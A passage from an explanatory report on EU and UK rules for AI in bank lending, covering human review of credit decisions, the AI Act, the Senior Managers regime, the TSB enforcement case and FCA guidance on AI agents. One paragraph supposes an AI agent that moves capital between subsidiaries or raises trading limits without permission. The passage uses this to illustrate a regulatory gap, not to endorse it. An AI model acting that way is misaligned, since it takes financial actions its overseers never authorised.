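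Banks may find data governance the hardest of the three. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few banks effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. Others were still listing their systems and assessing their own compliance. In 2026 and 2027 the EBA is promoting a common approach among supervisors, which should help banks that operate in several countries.

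### The right to a human review of a credit assessment

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* on consumer credit covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank cannot avoid this right by having an employee make the final decision.

The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer can also give their views and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, though a review does not guarantee a loan. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

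Reviewing decisions only when consumers ask takes far less staff time than checking every decision. If a bank refuses 20,000 consumers a year and one in ten asks for a review that takes an hour, the reviews take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. However, people who understand their rights are more likely to ask, and they may not be the people the software treats worst.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) also limits the data that lenders may use. According to a summary by the European Parliament, lenders have to assess income, expenses and other financial circumstances, but may not use sensitive data such as health records or treat social networks as an external source of data. The directive excludes mortgages and does not generally cover loans above €100,000 or loans to businesses.

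Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Unlike the GDPR or the AI Act, a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private bank. If a country transposes the directive late or badly, a customer generally cannot rely on the directive against the bank, although national courts must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can. A bank that lends in several countries therefore needs to check each country's law before settling on one review procedure.

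### One refused loan under all three laws

Suppose a nurse applies on a bank's website in January 2028 for a €12,000 loan to replace a kitchen. The bank buys a score from a credit agency that uses machine learning. The bank's software refuses anyone who scores below 600, and the nurse scores 585. The agency has mistakenly recorded against the nurse an unpaid phone bill belonging to someone with the same name.

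| Law | Why it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The score decides the outcome and no person is involved | An explanation from the agency and the right to contest the decision |
| Consumer credit directive | The assessment involves automated processing | An explanation and a review by the bank |
| AI Act | The score comes from a high-risk AI system | Notice that the bank uses AI, trained oversight and records |

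The bank's software refuses everyone below the cut-off, so the agency's score is a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The agency and the bank each need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The nurse asks the agency for an explanation and learns that the unpaid bill lowered the score by 40 points. Without it, the score would have been 625. The nurse proves that the bill belongs to someone else, and the agency corrects its records.

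The nurse also asks the bank for a review under the national law that implements the directive. A credit officer checks the nurse's payslips and existing debts. At 6% interest over five years, the repayments come to about €232 a month, which the nurse can afford, so the officer approves the loan. The right to a review would have helped the nurse little if the officer had only looked up the old score and confirmed the refusal.

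The AI Act should make the officer's job easier. If the scoring system came into use after the high-risk duties began, or its design has changed significantly since then, the Act requires its provider to design it so that staff can interpret and override its output. The bank must train the officer and give them authority to act on what they find. If the bank searches for other applicants affected by the same kind of error, the system's logs should help staff find them.

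The three laws would help a small business much less. A bakery that operates as a limited company would have none of the nurse's rights, because the GDPR and the AI Act's entry on credit scoring protect individuals. A baker who trades as an individual would normally have the rights under those two laws, but not the directive's right to a review, because the loan is for a business.

### How far these laws protect the bank

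Good data, working logs and trained overseers help a bank control its own risk as well as treat applicants fairly. The consumer credit directive also protects the bank by allowing a lender to grant a loan only if the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. Because this rule applies to each loan separately, a model could still grant so many individually reasonable loans that their combined expected losses exceed the board's limit.

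The directive also makes some of a bank's mistakes more expensive, because a lender may not cancel a loan, or change it to the consumer's disadvantage, on the grounds that the lender assessed creditworthiness incorrectly. The only exception is for consumers who knowingly withheld or falsified information.

Suppose a new version of the bank's model mistakes annual bonuses for monthly pay and approves 400 loans of €12,000 that the bank would otherwise have refused. If 10% of the borrowers default and the bank loses 60% of what they owe, the expected loss is

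$$400 \times €12{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.60 = €288{,}000$$

The rule is fair to borrowers, who may already have spent the money and did nothing wrong. It also gives the bank a strong financial reason to test the new version before approving it.

The right to a review can also create a gap in the bank's rules on who may approve loans. Customer-service staff who review refusals but have no power to lend can only repeat them. If the bank lets these staff approve loans without setting limits, they resemble Earnest's underwriters, who overrode the model without the approval that Earnest's policy required. The bank should give each reviewer a written lending limit and include the loans they approve in its totals.

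Outside consumer lending, these laws do little to stop a bank's software from acting without approval. An agent that moved capital between subsidiaries or raised a trading desk's limits without permission would not be making a decision about an individual, so neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the right to a credit review would apply. The agent would not be on the AI Act's high-risk list either. EU rules on capital and algorithmic trading would cover some of its actions, and the bank would have to prevent the rest by limiting the agent's permissions.

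## United Kingdom: personal accountability of senior managers

An agent's permissions prevent unauthorised actions only if someone sets them properly, and UK regulators can fine the executive responsible. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, makes named executives answerable for parts of the business. They can let software decide on loans, trades and payments without approving each one, but they must answer for how the bank chose, tested and supervised the software.

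### How the regime works

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis because regulators had found it hard to punish executives who could point to a committee's decision. The top tier consists of senior managers, such as the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The PRA or the FCA must approve them before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. The "other overall responsibility" role covers an executive who is the most senior person in charge of an area but holds no other senior management role.

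The bank itself must certify every year that employees below senior manager level are fit for their jobs if they could do significant harm. The FCA includes people who approve or monitor trading algorithms in this group. It has no equivalent category for people who approve lending models, though some of them need certification for other reasons.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Under a related provision, the duty of responsibility, a regulator that wants to punish a senior manager must show three things:

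- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The original plan would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016. A large loss is therefore not enough to show that a manager broke the rules. If a well-tested model fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, the manager may have broken no rule even if the bank loses £100 million.

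A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than could reasonably be expected. A manager who never learned what an agent was doing would be hard to convict, but a regulator could still ask why the manager didn't know.

### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, Sabadell's technology subsidiary SABIS built a new system. TSB moved most of its data there on the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected about 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

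The TSB migration was a failure of conventional technology, not AI. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, held the "other overall responsibility" role. He was accountable for the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. Before joining TSB, he had run SABIS's Spanish company.

The PRA's *Final Notice* to Carlos Abarca (2023) describes several warnings. TSB had problems with each of the services it moved early, including cash machines and its mobile app. Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest. SABIS also relied on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no contract. In October 2017, the chief risk officer warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still did not understand the risks in the services SABIS would provide.

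On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four most important subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. The next day, after three had replied, it wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. Most of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April, the day the last tests finished, Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He never asked SABIS for an updated letter. The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the SABIS letter.

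The PRA concluded that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It judged his conduct outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

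The direct causes of the outage were mainly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA fined Abarca for relying on the supplier's assurance without enough evidence, not for failing to find those faults himself.

### The same reasoning applied to a lending agent

Suppose a British bank buys an AI agent that approves loans of up to £50,000 to small firms. The head of business lending is the senior manager responsible. The PRA's reasoning about TSB would probably require that manager to do the following:

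| What happened at TSB | What the manager of the lending agent should do |
|---|---|
| Abarca relied on SABIS's expectation that it would be ready | Test the version that will run on the bank's own past applications |
| TSB did not reassess SABIS after the early services had problems | Investigate errors in the pilot before giving the agent more authority |
| TSB knew too little about the subcontractors | Find out whose model the agent uses and who will warn the bank of changes |
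| The board received one paragraph of assurance | Give the board the test results and a list of unsolved problems |
| TSB could not realistically return to the Lloyds system | Keep the old scoring model and enough credit officers to take over |

The PRA did not count the last point among Abarca's failings, but a bank that cannot reverse a change should require stronger evidence before making it.

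Suppose the agent grants 40 loans averaging £30,000 each day, or £1.2 million a day. The supplier then replaces the underlying model, and the agent starts to ignore applicants' existing debts. If the manager has arranged a daily comparison with the old scoring model, staff might stop the agent after two days, when it has lent £2.4 million. A manager who relies on a monthly report could find out after 20 working days, when the agent has lent £24 million.

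A regulator would have a much stronger case against the second manager. It might also ask the first manager why the contract allowed the supplier to change the model without notice. Neither would have to explain each loan, but both would need records, made at the time, of what they asked, what they learned and what they did about it.

The bank must also decide which manager is responsible. At TSB, Abarca and another senior manager shared responsibility for meeting the PRA's outsourcing rules. For a lending agent, the chief information officer might run the software, the chief risk officer's staff might validate it, and the head of lending might answer for the loans. If a model update leads to bad loans, each could reasonably think that someone else was responsible for checking the update. Statements of responsibilities generally describe areas of the business rather than individual systems.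 The bank's inventory should therefore name one senior manager for each agent and record what the others must do.

### The PRA's model risk principles

The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 covers what a bank should do to control its models. The PRA published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks with permission to calculate capital using internal models. It has five principles:

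1. Identify the bank's models and classify them by risk.
2. Set up governance, including a board that approves the framework and a senior manager responsible for it.
3. Develop, test and use models soundly.
4. Have independent staff validate them.
5. Limit the damage when a model performs badly, for example by restricting its use or adjusting its results.

The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes models with qualitative output, so an AI assistant that summarises a bakery's accounts in words could count as a model. The PRA also says banks should consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based tools that fall outside the definition but materially affect decisions. Wells Fargo's loan-modification software could have been one of these tools.

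Under SS1/23, the senior manager responsible for the model risk management framework must ensure that the bank has suitable policies, independent validation and enough staff, and that it corrects problems promptly. Business heads remain responsible for how they use models. If SS1/23 had applied to JPMorgan in 2012, supervisors could have asked a named person why nobody had automated the value-at-risk model.

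SS1/23 applies to any technology, but the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. Small updates to an AI model can add up to a large change. Suppose a bank treats an update as material if it changes more than 2% of lending decisions, and monthly retraining changes 0.5% each time. No single update reaches the threshold, but if each one affects different applicants, after a year the model decides 6% of cases differently from the version the bank approved. To catch this, staff should compare each new version with the last approved one rather than with last month's.

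SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, not a rule, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". Ignoring it would make it harder for a bank to show that it had met the binding rules on risk management, and for its senior manager to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

### Parliament's criticism and the regulators' reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a wait-and-see approach to AI, which it said could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It also asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for.

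The FCA committed in March to publishing examples of good and poor practice, but it did not agree that AI needed new rules. It says in guidance on its general approach that it will rely on existing frameworks, which it says already reduce many of the risks. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee in October that the FCA was not then asking for new powers over AI, Legal 500 reports.

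In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, which it had commissioned on AI in retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the senior managers regime will remain unchanged, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. The Treasury and the regulators had proposed in July 2025 to make the regime less burdensome, mainly by reducing paperwork and the number of appointments that need advance approval. Senior managers would still answer for their areas, so the proposals would make little difference to a manager responsible for an AI lending agent.

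Mondaq's *The Mills Review* lists the review's five levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest, a person operates the AI. At the fourth, a person approves the key steps, and at the fifth, a person only observes. A senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps should apply at every level, but the steps would differ. A manager whose staff approve an agent's proposals needs to know how many of the bad ones they catch. If staff only observe, the manager needs to know how much the agent could lend before staff stopped it.

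### The FCA's paper of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the promised examples in *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The paper contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. It covers AI that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another product or gives to staff to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It therefore covers a chatbot that helps a bank employee make a decision, even though the employee has the final say.

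The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their areas, and to seek expert help where they need it. It also wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, while others deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

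One firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI before deployment, which The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes as good practice. Some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and the FCA thinks many still invest too little in governance.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the FCA will ask who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. It advises firms to map their uses of AI, including AI that their suppliers depend on. For agents, a bank could extend this map into a register that lists each agent's owner, permissions, underlying model and date of last approval.

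The paper only partly answers the committee's question. "Reasonable steps to understand" an AI system could mean a short briefing or months of testing, and the FCA leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate. That flexibility suits firms of different sizes, but managers may not learn that they did too little until something goes wrong. However, a manager who ignored the published examples could hardly claim not to have been warned.

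In November the FCA followed up with a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), explaining what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in finance. The senior managers regime covers people at regulated financial firms, so an executive at an unregulated AI company would not normally have a personal duty under it.

### Whether it is fair to blame the manager

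Some managers have good reason to worry about answering for AI. They may have no reliable explanation of why a language model refused a loan, and the supplier may change the model overnight. The bank's manager can be fined even though the person who ordered the change works for a company outside the regime. Members of the industry body TheCityUK, consulted for the Mills Review, wanted clarity on how the regime applies where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated.

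Personal liability could also make managers too cautious, or encourage them to collect documents mainly for their own defence. At TSB, outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the bank's migration, and executives answered a grid of assurance questions with supporting evidence. These documents did not make up for accepting the supplier's confirmation without enough challenge.

The main reply is that managers chose to use the system. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA's consistent message is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. The PRA took the same view of individuals in the TSB case. A manager who cannot explain a model can still limit the loans it makes, test its results, keep a fallback and refuse to use it for important decisions.

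This reply is convincing when a manager decided to buy the lending agent. It is less convincing when a supplier adds AI to software the bank already uses, or when a new manager inherits an agent from a predecessor. In those cases, it is fair to ask whether the manager made a reasonable effort to find out about the system and what they did once they knew. A new head of lending might need a few weeks to review an inherited agent, but could lower its lending limit on the first day.

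As the regulators apply it, the duty requires managers to act as a competent person in their position would, without the unfair demand that they guarantee AI never makes mistakes. Banks may be fairly comfortable with this standard. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises responses to an earlier discussion paper on AI, reports that respondents considered existing governance and the senior managers regime sufficient for AI risks. However, firms that would rather avoid new rules had a reason to give that answer, and the discussion took place before banks used agents widely.

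A greater weakness is that punishment comes late. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after TSB's outage, and his fine was about a tenth of one year's income. Damage to an executive's career may deter others more than the fine does. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but an open investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

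A lending agent could go through dozens of versions in five years. To judge its manager fairly, investigators would need to know which version was running, what the tests had shown and what the manager had been told at the time. The bank should keep those records for years after it replaces the agent, because without them a manager could escape blame for a careless decision or struggle to defend a sound one.
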